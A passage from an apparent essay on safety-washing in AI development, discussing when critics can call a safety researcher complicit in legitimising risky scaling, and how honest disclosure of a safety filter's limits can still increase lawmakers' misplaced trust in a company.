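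Critics who allege legitimation need a counterfactual. They should say whose acceptance increased, and what those people would have done without the researcher, team or company in question. The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and causality* that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making a difference to it. If he is right, critics need a counterfactual even to call a researcher complicit.

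Lepora and Goodin require less, because they also count potential contributions. On their account, a critic need only show that lobbyists use Ines's results, not that the results killed the bill, to fairly ask her to justify her position. But to show that she should leave, the critic would have to argue that the added scaling outweighs the protection her filter provides. Many arguments about safety-washing start with evidence that a researcher should justify her position and end by asserting that she should leave.

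It would be unfair to demand a precise estimate from critics who can't see a developer's records. The developer could help by publishing what its lobbyists tell lawmakers about its safety research. Critics could then compare those statements with the research and ask the lawmakers' staff what persuaded them.

### Why more honesty can add to the cover

Honesty is the remedy for deceptive safety-washing, because support that rests on a false belief should end once people learn the truth. With legitimation, honesty can instead increase support, because people are more impressed by claims they can believe.

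Suppose a lawmaker has heard that the filter blocks two in three dangerous requests. She thinks there is an even chance that this is true, and that otherwise the filter does nothing. If the risk without the filter is 30 in 1,000, she will estimate the present risk at 20 in 1,000. An independent evaluator then confirms Halden's figure, and her estimate falls to 10 in 1,000. If she would tolerate a risk of 15 in 1,000, she can now drop her objection. She is justified in doing so because the evaluator corrected her overestimate of the risk from Halden's model.

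It becomes a problem if she then trusts Halden about things the evaluators never tested, such as hacking. Each new admission of weakness could strengthen that trust. The evaluators might add to it even if they make no mistakes, because their presence is reassuring.

Halden should keep telling people how much danger it has removed, but also say how much remains, so that an impressive reduction doesn't hide a risk that lawmakers would still reject. Where nobody can estimate the remaining risk, as with superintelligence, it should say so just as prominently.

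Ines could write on the first page of her next report that the filter misses one dangerous request in three, that her team hasn't tested the model's ability to hack, and that she supports the inspection bill for both reasons. A lawmaker might admire her candour and still vote against the bill.
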